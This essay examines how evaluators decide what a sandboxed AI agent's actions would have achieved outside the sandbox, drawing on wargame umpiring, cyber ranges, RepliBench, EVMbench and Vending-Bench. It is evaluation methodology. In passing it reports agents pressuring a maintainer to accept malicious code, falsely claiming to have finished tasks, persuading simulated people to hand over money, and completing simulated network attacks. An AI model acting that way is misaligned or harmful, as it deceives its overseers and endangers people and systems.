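# Adjudicating simulated consequences in sandboxed evaluations of autonomous agents

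## What has to be decided when a sandboxed agent acts on the outside world

In AI testing, adjudication means deciding what an agent's action would have achieved if the test hadn't blocked its effects, and what to tell the agent about the result. The term comes from wargaming, where umpires have done this for armies since the early nineteenth century. AI evaluators need adjudication because they now test agents, and much of an agent's ordinary work depends on other people.

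An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest version as a loop in which a language model reads the task and the record of its earlier steps, calls a tool, receives the result and calls the next. Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes software for building sandboxes. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (AISI, 2025) explains that evaluators take this precaution because they cannot easily predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue aims nobody gave it. The main worry is that it will accidentally damage infrastructure.

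For many tasks, sandboxing does not distort the measurement. If an agent has to write a program, the program runs or crashes inside the sandbox, and nobody has to judge the result. But the success of an action on the outside world depends on people or systems that are not in the sandbox. For example, if an agent sends an email to a wholesaler, no wholesaler will read it.

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to open a small online shop and gives it a browser, an email account and a modest budget that exists only as a number in a file. Six things must happen before the shop can earn anything. A supplier has to grant credit to a business with no trading history. A freelancer has to agree to photograph the goods. A marketplace has to approve the seller's account, and an advertising platform has to accept the advertisement. Customers have to buy. A payment firm has to release the money, which it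 may hold back from a new merchant if the pattern of sales looks odd.

None of these parties is in the sandbox, yet the evaluation has to produce a capability estimate, which is a figure or judgement about what the agent can do, such as setting up a working shop in seven runs out of ten. The adjudicator, which may be a rule, a person, a panel or a language model, supplies the six answers in each run. These answers matter because real outsiders sometimes refuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one case in which an agent with open internet access pressed a software maintainer to approve its malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

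### What happened, and what the agent hears about it

A ruling is an adjudicator's decision about one action, and it has two parts: "what happened and who knows it". The phrase comes from Pete Pellegrino, who led wargame adjudication at the U.S. Naval War College and described the job as applying rules and managing information. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) summarise his talk in *War Gaming Research Forum*. His adjudicators see every side's orders but send each player only fragments, because no real command sees the whole battle.

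If the adjudicator decides that the supplier refuses credit to the shop, the supplier's reply could still take different forms. A polite refusal that mentions the missing trading history might lead a competent agent to offer a deposit. If the reply is two lines promising that the accounts department will be in touch, the agent might instead wait for a fortnight of simulated time. Some facts should probably stay hidden altogether. For example, a marketplace that has marked an account for review may not tell the seller.

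Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, uses a language model to write suppliers' replies and a formula to calculate sales. When the agent emails a wholesaler that exists in the real world, GPT-4o writes the reply, using information about that firm from a web search. For each product, GPT-4o also supplies three numbers once: normal daily sales, a reference price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each one per cent change in price. With an elasticity of −2, a price ten per cent above the reference reduces sales by about a fifth. The program then adjusts for weekday, month, weather and the variety of goods on offer, adds random noise, and caps the result at the stock available. Each morning the agent learns what sold, but it is not told the elasticity, so it has to work out from sales alone whether its prices are too high.

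### Why a ruling differs from a grade

Grading means scoring a finished run. The main grade in Vending-Bench is the agent's final net worth: its cash, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold stock at wholesale prices. If the evaluator later decides that unsold stock should be valued lower, they can recompute every score from the log without changing the runs.

A mistaken ruling is harder to undo, because the agent has already acted on it. Turnitsa (2016) notes in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* that when referees determine results by their own analysis, they in effect create the next situation for the players to react to. If the supplier wrongly grants credit on day three, the agent has stock on day six, customers on day ten and a dispute with the payment firm on day twenty, none of which would otherwise have happened.

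In one Vending-Bench run, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and so could not stock the machine. It searched for a nonexistent support team, wrote to an "Executive Team" to complain that it had exhausted every channel without a response, and then announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent tried to contact the FBI. The original mistake was the agent's own, but a real operator with a delivery problem can usually reach someone who will tell it to wait, and it is hard to know how much of the later collapse such a reply would have prevented. Across five runs the same model averaged a net worth of $2,217.93, well above the $844.05 of the one human who tried the task, so a single derailment strongly affects any judgement of its reliability.

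An evaluator might respond to a disputed ruling by replaying the run from that point. OPAnalytics' *Adjudication*, a set of notes for a 2020 Australian Defence Force course, lists the obstacles to doing this in wargames: the software may not allow it, there may be no time, and players remember the first version, so someone who failed by being aggressive may play cautiously the second time. Software agents avoid the memory problem, since an evaluator can restore a saved state in which the agent has no record of the abandoned branch. Everything after the ruling still has to run again, with new rulings.

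Comparing agents with a baseline in the same simulation gives some protection against errors in how it models customers. In *AutoVend* (2026), a successor of sorts to *Vending-Bench*, one agent manages 20 vending machines, and four of the five agents tested fell short of a rule-based inventory program. If the simulated customers buy too freely, they presumably do so for the program as well as for the agents. This helps with ranking them, but not with estimating what an agent would earn from real customers.

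### When nobody rules

An evaluator can't avoid these decisions by leaving outsiders out of the sandbox, because the omission then determines the outcome. For example, there may be nobody who could refuse or intervene. An outcome settled by what the sandbox leaves out is an unstated ruling.

The effect of an omission depends on the action. The shop needs the supplier and the freelancer to agree, so if neither replies, the result is the same as if both had refused. It only needs the payment firm not to object, so if the evaluator builds a payment page but no fraud department, every payout clears. An omission can therefore produce a false fail, where an action is ruled not to work when it would have, or a false pass, where an action is ruled to work when it would not have.

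The risk of a false pass is clearest in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so it could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. In effect, the test was run as if no one would investigate an alert. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a later version of the model also solved AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, and AISI is now building tests with active defences.

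Leaving defenders out of a sandbox can greatly change how much an attacking agent captures. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacking agent's results on the same networks with and without defending agents. On two of them, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every target when it was alone and none against the most effective defence. On a military-grade scenario, it went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. The team includes staff of a security company and of a firm that supplies such exercises, so it has an interest in showing that defenders are worth adding. But when a smaller model defended a corporate network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no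 defence. Adding a defender to the sandbox therefore does not remove the need for a ruling, because much of the outcome then depends on which defender the evaluator picks.

### The wargamers' vocabulary

In a wargame or cyber exercise the people who make these decisions usually sit in the white cell, the control team that rules on actions and plays everyone who is not a player. (Usage varies. Pellegrino keeps the two jobs apart, with a white cell for the surrounding characters and an adjudication cell for the results.)

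The *War Gamers' Handbook* of the U.S. Naval War College distinguishes methods by how much freedom the adjudicator has. In rigid adjudication, rules, tables or code fixed in advance determine the outcomes, as in chess. In free adjudication, the adjudicator uses judgement to decide outcomes, which the handbook compares to judging an art show. In semi-rigid adjudication, rules give a first result, which the adjudicator may change. For the online shop, a rigid rule might deny credit to any business less than a year old. A free adjudicator would read the agent's email and decide as a supplier would. A semi-rigid adjudicator would start from the denial and might overturn it because the agent had offered a deposit.

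Adjudication is closed when the adjudicators decide the result without the players, and open when the players are present and discuss it. An agent that receives only the supplier's answer is under closed adjudication. The adjudication would be open if the agent could argue with the evaluator about what a supplier would do.

Rigid and free adjudication both grew out of one Prussian game, Kriegsspiel. Georg Leopold von Reiswitz devised it, and the king sponsored its introduction into the army in 1812. In 1824 Reiswitz's son added dice and tables that converted each throw into losses, according to the troops, the range and the ground. By the 1870s, according to *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019), officers were complaining that this was slow and artificial. In an example given in 1873 by Klemens Meckel, a veteran of the war with France, three platoons attack two entrenched ones across an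 open field. Even if the attackers lose a third of their men on the way, they arrive with equal numbers, and by the tables they still have a good chance of winning. Meckel thought their morale would have suffered long before that, and wanted the umpire to reconsider the odds after each round. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois went further and replaced the dice, the tables and the detailed rules with the decisions of the umpire, who gave reasons afterwards.

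Umpires already used their own judgement in the earlier Reiswitz games. In an earlier article on the first wargames, Schuurman calls the umpire a "rule sink": the printed rules could stay short because the umpire handled the complications and forbade unrealistic moves. Rigid games also continued alongside Verdy's free version. Free games needed very good umpires, which the General Staff had and an ordinary regiment might not. The trade-off is much the same today. Free adjudication can deal with situations the rules don't cover, but, as Turnitsa observes, it takes a great deal of the referees' time and lets in their opinions and biases. Fixed rules limit the adjudicator's bias during play, though OPAnalytics notes that the need for good judgement then moves to the game's designer. In Vending-Bench, for example, a language model chose the numbers in the formula for the simulated customers.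 Epstein (2026) tried the rigid, semi-rigid and free methods on AI judges in *Thumb on the scale*.

### Four views on who should decide

Some evaluators would count only what fixed rules and executed actions can settle. They would write the supplier's credit policy as code, and drop the supplier from the test if nobody could write a defensible rule. Others favour human experts, and would have someone who has worked in trade credit read the agent's email. An LLM simulator is a cheaper substitute for that person. It is a language model that writes the replies of the tools, people or systems an agent deals with, as GPT-4o did for the wholesalers in Vending-Bench. The evaluator can also let the agent write to a real supplier, using real money.

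Much of the disagreement is about judgement. People who prefer fixed rules want two agents that send the same email to get the same answer. A person or a language model may not give the same answer twice. Wargamers and AI evaluators can measure this inconsistency as a noise floor, the share of outcomes that change when the same adjudicator rules again on the same actions. One objection to fixed rules is that a rule can be consistent and still be wrong about how suppliers behave. A harder, underlying dispute is whether any adjudicator, including the author of the rules, can be neutral.

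The views can also lead to different mistakes. A test that ignores persuasion will produce false fails when a good email would have won the credit, while a simulated supplier that agrees too easily will produce false passes. False fails are the greater concern when testing whether an agent is dangerous, but a business about to give the agent its bank details should worry more about false passes.

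Testing in the real world avoids having to invent the supplier, but the real supplier may not have agreed to take part, the harm may be real, and nobody can run the same week of trading twice. Advocates of real-world testing argue that an agent that can tell the supplier is simulated may write a different email from the one it would send to a real firm. Even a perfectly accurate adjudicator could not correct for this, because it rules only on the email the agent actually wrote.

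## The view that only fixed rules and executed actions should count

People who favour rigid adjudication want results that a sceptic can check. Suppose two companies' agents email a simulated supplier to ask for credit, and the evaluator reports that only one of them got it. If a person or a language model made the decision, the losing company can complain that the adjudicator was inconsistent or knew whose agent it was judging. If the evaluator used a rule written before the test, that company, or another laboratory a year later, can apply the rule to both emails and get the same results. Fixing the rule in advance also prevents an umpire from bending it during the run to help one side.

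On this view, it is best for an action to actually run, as an agent's program does in a sandbox. The evaluator should therefore build a working copy of the outside system where possible and write a rule only where it isn't.

### Tables in place of an umpire

Wargamers have long used fixed rules to decide outcomes. In a typical combat results table, each column stands for a ratio of strengths, such as two to one, and each row for a dice roll. The umpire works out the ratio, rolls the dice, and reads the result where the row and column meet. The defender might retreat, for example, or both sides might lose a quarter of their strength. Because of the dice, the same attack can end differently each time, but both sides face the same odds, and a computer version can reproduce a game exactly by reusing its random numbers.

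At the U.S. Naval War College, two research groups, Halsey Alfa and Halsey Bravo, have student officers fight the same two or three scenarios repeatedly to find out what works best for each side. Alfa, which dates from 2003, studies a naval war in the Pacific against an opponent of nearly equal strength. Burns and colleagues summarise an account of the method by Craig Koerner of Halsey Alfa. The numbers in the groups' adjudication tables come from analysis of real operations, exercises, experiments and operational tests, from campaign studies and intelligence assessments, and from a book of combat assessments from the groups' own earlier games. Most of the tables are spreadsheets that every team can open. The adjudicators assess every shot, individually or in batches, and the long series of games lets Koerner look for patterns in what gets forces killed.

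Koerner calls even this style semi-rigid, and one of the sources is partly circular. If an old table overstated a missile's accuracy, the games that used it will have recorded too many hits, and the book could carry the error into the next table. Data from trials and operations should limit this for weapons that have been fired.

A table may also be based on another model. At the same forum, Charles Starkey of the analysis company Group W described STORM, a computer model of military campaigns that can simulate 30 days of fighting between ten brigades a side within seconds, which makes it easy to run repeatedly. But STORM's ground losses depend on coefficients that analysts fit to a more detailed model's output for an imagined 48-hour engagement. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the detailed model.

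### Working copies of outside services

AI evaluators can often improve on a table by copying the service itself. AISI did this in 2025 for *RepliBench*, its set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. In one, the agent has to open an account with a simulated cloud computing provider, which includes passing simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to set up working copies of itself across a network of machines.

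Running the second task in a sandbox changes little, since software installs on a test machine much as it does on any other. The first task depends on an assumption about the provider. The agent has to complete the sign-up process, but the evaluator decides what that process includes. A real provider might check a new customer again a week later, and a simulation that ends at the sign-up page leaves out that check.

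AISI deals with this by drawing conclusions mainly from failure. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but AISI does not conclude that a model that can do all of them could replicate in the real world. This is a sensible way to use an incomplete simulation, provided that the simulation is no harder than the real world and the agent really tried. The agents did not always try. Some models reported finishing tasks on which they had taken no action, and some noticed the simulation and refused to continue.

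A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. By that measure, the best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Every model failed a simulated identity check like those financial firms run on new customers. AISI expected better image generation to change that soon, and results from 2025 are a poor guide to present models.

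In RepliBench, the models also persuaded some simulated people to hand over money. A strict believer in fixed rules would set that result aside. Whether a simulated person pays depends on how somebody designed that person, even if the software around the conversation works.

### Transactions on a copied blockchain

Blockchains come closest to the ideal. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it according to its code. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, point out that every computer on the network reaches the same result if it starts from the same state and processes the same transactions. An evaluator who copies a contract into a sandbox therefore has the actual counterparty and doesn't need to guess how it would respond.

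OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes advantage of this. It contains 117 known flaws from 40 security audits of smart contracts. In one mode the agent tries to take money from contracts on a private local blockchain. A program then replays the agent's transactions in order and checks the chain to see whether the attack worked, so nobody has to judge whether it would have succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, against 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

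The assumptions are in the setting. OpenAI notes that the chain starts clean rather than as a copy of the live one, that stand-ins replace some contracts, and that replaying transactions in sequence excludes anything that depends on precise timing.

Peng and colleagues built a closer copy of the live chain. They collected 22 real attacks, all later than mid-February 2026, and gave agents a snapshot from one block before each attack. An attempt counted only if replaying it left the attacker with a net profit. Five agent set-ups tried all 22 cases, and none of the 110 attempts succeeded, although the agent that was best at finding flaws had detected 65% of the flaws. The version of the benchmark paper that they cite reports a top score of 72.2% on the original curated tasks.

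The unrealistic chain can't be blamed for the whole difference, because too much else changed. The new attacks came after the release of every model in the test, while many of the older audits may have been in the models' training data. The agents also had no hints, and had to collect the state of the chain and prepare the funds themselves. The experiments ended on March 8, 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Zhou works for BlockSec, a blockchain security company, and Peng was an intern there, which gives them some interest in finding that human auditors are still necessary. Both tests used strict, repeatable rules, yet one produced a score above 70% and the other produced zero, so a bank or an exchange can't use repeatability to determine which score applies to its own contracts.

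Even a perfect copy of a blockchain leaves out the people who use it. If an exchange is a smart contract, the agent's trades move its price by the same formula in the copy as on the live chain. But the copy has no other traders who might respond to the new price, or contract owners who might step in.

Human judgement can also be hidden in a fixed answer key. In EVMbench's detection mode, the agent lists the flaws it finds and a grader compares them with those that human auditors reported. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the data and found at least four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice. An agent that rightly ignores them loses marks every time any laboratory runs the test.

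### Cyber ranges without defenders

A cyber range is a network of working computers built for practice attacks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI switched to building its own ranges because the public hacking puzzles it had been adapting were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The target machines on a range run real software, so nobody has to rule on whether a break-in worked. However, the range may have no defenders who would respond to the break-in.

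Ranges show progress well because each new model faces the same network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, reports results for a 32-step attack on a corporate network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April with ten times that budget. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first version.

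The step counts are about as solid as evaluation results get, because the machines determine whether an agent has completed a step. Converting those counts into human effort is less solid, because someone has to estimate the hours. The paper estimates that an expert would need 14 hours for the full attack, whereas AISI gave 20 hours in its account of the Mythos Preview tests.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls and that its designers did not deliberately include a way in. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6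 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months on the range, and AISI's chief executive said they had expected it to last a lot longer.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that Zero Energy's automatic defences included endpoint protection, software that watches individual machines for malicious activity. But Zero Energy had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to incidents.

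GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6. If such an attack raised an alert two hours in on a real company's network, an analyst might investigate and disconnect a machine, dismiss the alert, or be asleep. On the range, nothing happens after that alert or any later one. This amounts to an unstated ruling that defenders never respond, and it is applied as consistently as any table.

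AISI is open about this, as it was about the April tests. For Zero Energy, Zorz lists a longer set of qualifications:

- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulated set-up.
- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services on which most organisations depend.
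- A configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

Unlike the rest, the configuration error was unintended. It let the models skip a stage of the attack, so they passed that stage without any evaluator deciding that they should. Mistakes like this can go unnoticed in a range built from real software until an agent finds them.

AISI also said that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve the results. The two models that succeeded every time could improve only in speed or cost. The caveat matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failures may partly reflect how AISI ran it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a related caution about AISI's earlier comparison of open and closed models. AISI gave the range results less weight than results on narrower tasks because there were fewer range scenarios,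 and because a failure on a range could come from either poor hacking skills or an inability to keep a long plan going.

### What a rule cannot execute

The obvious remedy is to add defenders to the range, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did. Across all their scenarios, the attackers' share of captured targets fell from 41–100% to 0–55%. Every command a defending agent gives runs on a real machine, so in one sense the whole contest is executed. But a language model chooses the commands, and no two runs unfold in the same way, so the evaluator can no longer guarantee that the same attack gets the same result.

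Evaluators also have to decide where to place the defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried a single defender at a network bottleneck, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender controlling all the machines. A real company's defenses might resemble any of these arrangements or none of them.

A scripted defender would make results repeatable again. For example, the range could disconnect any machine that raises three alerts. But someone would have to justify choosing three rather than ten, and an agent that worked out the rule could stop at two. A deeper problem is that a defender's response depends on attention, which is hard to put in a table. Koerner gave the forum a military example, in which a headquarters has so much going on that a vulnerable unit slips through unseen. Asked what happens then, he said, "we really don't know, that's incredibly hard to model." A security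 team with hundreds of alerts to read is hard to model for the same reason.

Public opinion is another gap in the rules. Burns and colleagues report that adjudicators struggle to judge how a propaganda campaign would affect it, largely because there are no rules or tables for such effects. Customer behavior in a market is only a little easier to model. Vending-Bench's formula calculates how sales fall when the agent raises a price, but it doesn't account for a competitor responding by opening a cheaper machine nearby.

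In the online shop example, the supplier's trust is the hardest part to judge by fixed rules. A program could check whether the agent's email mentions a deposit, a registered address and a trade reference, but it would score a clumsy email the same as a convincing one if both mentioned all three. The check is consistent, but it doesn't test whether the agent can win anyone's confidence. If the evaluator drops the supplier instead, the evaluation covers building the shop but not getting it stocked.

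### The case for a narrow claim

Supporters of fixed rules can accept all these limits and still prefer a narrow claim about executed actions to a broad one that rests on opinion. GPT-6.2 Astra took over this particular network in 12 of 12 runs with nobody responding, and readers can add their own views about how fast a security team would have acted. Suppose a panel of experts had instead estimated that the model would defeat 40% of well-defended companies. That number would combine the model's skill with the panel's beliefs about defenders, and a reader who disagreed with those beliefs could not separate the two. Evaluators who want both kinds of result can report them separately.

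This is a good argument for always publishing the narrow result, but a weaker one for publishing nothing else, because the people who use these tests have broad decisions to make. According to Constantin, AISI said that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Both responses seem reasonable, but to get to either from 12 successes on an unstaffed network, someone has to judge how much difference staff would make, and no fixed rule governed that judgement.

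How far a narrow result generalizes also depends on which outside party is missing. Removing defenders makes an attack easier, so a model that cannot take over an unwatched network would probably also fail against a security team, but a model that succeeds might not succeed against one. In the shop, a missing supplier makes the task harder, so success is more informative than failure. An evaluator who wants to know which agents a real supplier might have trusted needs someone to read the email sent to the supplier.

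## The view that human experts should rule, as in wargames and cyber exercises

People can only write rules for actions they have thought of. Suppose the agent running the online shop offers to translate the supplier's catalogue into German in return for thirty days' credit. A credit policy written in advance probably doesn't cover this, so a rigid adjudicator has to refuse the credit or ignore the offer. Someone who has spent ten years granting trade credit can read the email and judge whether a small wholesaler would have taken the offer or suspected a scam.

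Supporters of human adjudication expect this to matter more as agents become more capable and try more things that nobody foresaw. Wargamers have the same problem with new weapons. At the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues summarise, Jeremy Sepinsky, who designs wargames at the US research organisation CNA, recommended having experts decide the result through argument when a game explores future technology, because nobody knows which numbers to put into a model.

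Pellegrino told the forum that experts also follow rules, which are internal and built up from experience. These rules cover much that the expert has never written down, but nobody else can read them, and two experts may have very different rules. He also acknowledged that some of the rules rest on little experience. His adjudicators know their trade in peacetime, but he doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea. A credit manager is in a better position, having seen which applicants paid and which disappeared.

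### One turn of a Naval War College game

A large game at the College usually lasts five days. The first day is mostly briefings, and the last is for closing sessions. In between, the teams often make two moves each day.

A team typically plays a fleet or task force commander. It decides what its forces should do and enters the orders into a tool that works like email with maps. The adjudicators usually sit together in one room, sometimes grouped by type of warfare or by region. They first sort the orders and put them in time order, to see where each side's ships would be when the other side's aircraft arrived. This can take up a third of their time. Then they talk through the places where the two sides' orders collide, and the experts among them argue about what would have happened. Once they settle on a result, they write each team its own situation report, which the team uses to plan its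 next move.

Players usually dislike the report because it contradicts what they expected and they can't see the information the adjudicators had. Pellegrino calls the resulting quarrels "SME on SME violence" (an SME is a subject matter expert). The quarrels waste time, and some players stop trying because they think the game is unrealistic, but complaints also alert the adjudicators to rulings that look wrong to someone with relevant experience. An evaluator doesn't get that warning if the agent accepts the supplier's refusal without complaint.

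With two moves a day, the adjudicators have about two hours for each, and they can't run late without delaying the next move. In Global 14B, one of the College's big games, the teams submitted an average of 683 orders per move, which the adjudicators turned into 214 pieces of feedback. If they had the usual two hours and spent a third of it sorting, as a group they had about seven seconds left for each order. They must have split up the work and treated many orders together, and most orders can't have received much expert judgement, even though the game was built around it.

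Other organisations give their adjudicators more time. Navy Warfare Development Command, which writes and tests tactics for the US Navy, runs its games by email. The teams have two weeks to plan a move, the adjudicators have two more to rule on it, and recent games have had only two moves. At Army Futures Command, about five people run a semi-rigid game in which a single turn takes around six hours. Four more people usually record what the players did and why.

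Will Startin, who designs the Navy's email games, said that his adjudicators try to reach a result they can explain to the players, including the assumptions and documents behind it, rather than predict the actual outcome. AI evaluators could easily copy this practice. An expert who refuses the shop credit could explain why in two sentences, and a reader who knows the trade could then dispute a specific point.

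Adjudicators also have to work out what a player meant. Startin's team asks the player when an order is unclear, and has not found a satisfactory tool to interpret orders automatically. Guessing can badly distort the findings. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studied the records of Cold War games, described one of the few in which players used nuclear weapons. The Soviet team had submitted a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency, but never had the chance to give it. One participant in the forum thought the control team should have asked first, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. An evaluator faces a similar choice if an agent drafts a fraudulent invoice and leaves it in a folder. If the adjudicator treats the invoice as sent, the log will record a fraud the agent may never have committed.

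### How control runs a cyber exercise

In a live cyber exercise, a red team attacks a network and a blue team defends it. *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014), from the US research organisation MITRE, divides the remaining work between a control group, which drives the scenario, and a white team, which referees and observes. Many exercises put both jobs in the white cell. The white cell also plays the neutral parties, for which *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) uses the standard name Green. In the shop, these would include the supplier and the payment firm.

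The planners write a master scenario event list months in advance. It gives the order and time of each planned event, or inject, and the reaction they expect from the trainees. In one of Kick's examples, the red team sends staff an email that appears to come from the exercise leader, with a link to a harmless file that sets off virus alarms. In another, red team members walk around the building looking for unlocked computers and leave notes on the screens.

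Unlike a ruling, an inject doesn't respond to anything a player did, which makes it useful for comparing agents. If the evaluator waits for angry customers to turn up in the simulated shop, one agent may meet three and another none. An inject can give every agent the same angry customer on day twelve.

Role players supply the ordinary activity on the network. In a 2010 student exercise run by the US National Security Agency, a "Gray Cell" generated harmless traffic so that the students couldn't assume that all activity was hostile. According to the NSA, its members also imitated untrained users whose mistakes helped the attackers. *Locked Shields 2013* (Kasak, 2013), a briefing on the large annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, listed the simulation of users among the exercise's unsolved challenges.

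The players see only their own screens and messages, while control tries to track the true state of the whole exercise. At the Cyber Guard exercise, administrators directed the red team's attacks from the white cell, according to Military Times' *Inside the Pentagon's secretive preparations for a cyber 9/11* (2016). Some exercises run on networks in daily use, where a real intruder could appear, so control may still not know whether an alarm is part of the game. Kick therefore wants the red team to be able to confirm or deny its involvement within 30 minutes of being asked.

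Control sometimes announces an effect that nobody has carried out, which practitioners call white-carding. Kick advises control to have a "paper card" ready in case the red team's attack fails, so that the defenders can still practise their response. This makes sense for training, since the organisers have spent a lot to bring everyone together. But anyone who used the exercise to measure the attackers' skill would be counting an attack as successful when control knew it had failed.

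Organisers also hold back real effects out of caution. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office on fiscal year 2015, found that exercise authorities seldom allowed attacks as severe as an advanced enemy would carry out, because they feared disrupting other training. As a result, the office had little real data on how far such attacks would spread or how long they would last. If controllers merely declare that the mail server is down, observers can learn how the staff cope without email, but not whether an attacker could have taken the server down. By fiscal year 2023, DOT&E was reporting that many commands had made the threats in their exercises more realistic.

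White-carding can still be useful in an AI evaluation. If no agent persuades the supplier, the evaluator learns nothing about how the agents would handle stock, customers or a dispute over payment. The evaluator could declare that the supplier has agreed and let the run continue, as long as the published result doesn't credit the agent with persuading the supplier.

The organisers of Locked Shields save human judgement for questions that machines can't settle. In 2013 the red team could prove a break-in to a chat server by producing a code stored there. Slides by Tallinn University of Technology (2024) show that software checks whether services are still available, while the red team scores stolen data and defaced websites. The white team handles the scenario, the media and the legal side, among other things. The shop could work the same way, with software testing whether the checkout page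 functions, so that a person would only have to read the letter to the supplier.

### Putting odds on the supplier's decision

In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat, a British Army major who runs the UK's defence wargaming school, classes politics, morale, influence and cyber as "unmeasurable" contests. A supplier's trust belongs in the same class. Wargamers have several ways to settle such contests by argument.

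In a matrix game, a player states an action, the result they want, and reasons it should work, and other players give reasons it might not. The Naval Postgraduate School's wargamers told the 2022 forum that the players can then settle the outcome by consensus or vote, an umpire can decide it, or the group can average the probabilities its members suggest, with or without weights.

In CNA's debate method, experts contribute what they know, challenge each other and eventually compromise on a plausible outcome, with the players there to explain and defend their decisions. Sepinsky thinks this works best with few players, and that confidence in the result should rise with the number of experts and how much they know. An advantage is that everyone hears the reasons, but in the shop test the method would let the agent plead its case to the panel. An agent that persuaded five evaluators that the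 supplier would agree would have shown some skill at persuasion, but by persuading the evaluators instead of the supplier. It would be better to have one expert argue for the agent's email and another against it, and to leave the agent out of the discussion.

A group that talks until it agrees may end up with the opinion of its most confident member. An estimative method reduces this risk by having each participant give odds independently before any discussion, then taking the median (the middle value). The answers have to be numbers. When someone says an outcome will "definitely" happen or is "impossible", Mouat asks for the percentage chance, and he points out that English has no adjective that most people take to mean 30%.

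Suppose the shop's agent emails a wholesaler to ask for £2,000 of stock on thirty days' credit. It admits that the business is new, offers a quarter of the money up front and links to the half-finished shop. The evaluator gives the email to five people who have worked in trade credit, along with a description of the wholesaler's size and how badly it needs customers. Each writes down a probability that the wholesaler would agree, and the answers are 10%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 80%. The median is 30%, but the 80% answer raises the average to 35%.

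The panelists with the highest and lowest estimates should then explain their reasoning. The optimist may have noticed that a deposit of that size would cover most of the wholesaler's own costs, and the pessimist that the email has no company registration number. If either point changes anyone's mind, everyone writes a second estimate, and the evaluator keeps both sets. Suppose the median stays at 30%. The adjudicator then draws a random number from 1 to 100, and the wholesaler agrees if it is 30 or lower.

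A yes-or-no ruling may leave out too much detail. Mouat divides success and failure into grades, including an "unfortunate success". Here, the wholesaler might agree to supply only half the order on credit. The panel also has to decide what reply, if any, the agent gets. A wholesaler that refused because of the missing registration number might give that reason, which would let a competent agent fix the problem and write again, or it might not reply.

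Because the draw is random, the same email can win credit in one run and fail in the next. Real suppliers are unpredictable too, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but the evaluator should record the 30% as well as the outcome. Otherwise a reader may think the agent was persuasive when it was only lucky. The spread of the experts' answers also matters. If they had been 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%, the median would be the same, but the experts would agree far more about how suppliers behave.

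### Plausible outcomes and likely ones

The long record of expert adjudication in wargames supports its use in AI evaluation less than it first appears to, because most wargamers don't use it to predict what would really happen. Participants in the 2022 forum agreed that a ruling should give players a plausible outcome to respond to, not a prediction. Pellegrino said it is a mistake to focus on the adjudicated results instead of the players' decisions.

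A capability estimate does depend on those results. A success rate for the shop is partly an estimate of how often suppliers and customers would have cooperated. If the supplier could plausibly agree or refuse, an adjudicator whose rulings only need to be plausible can choose either answer every time.

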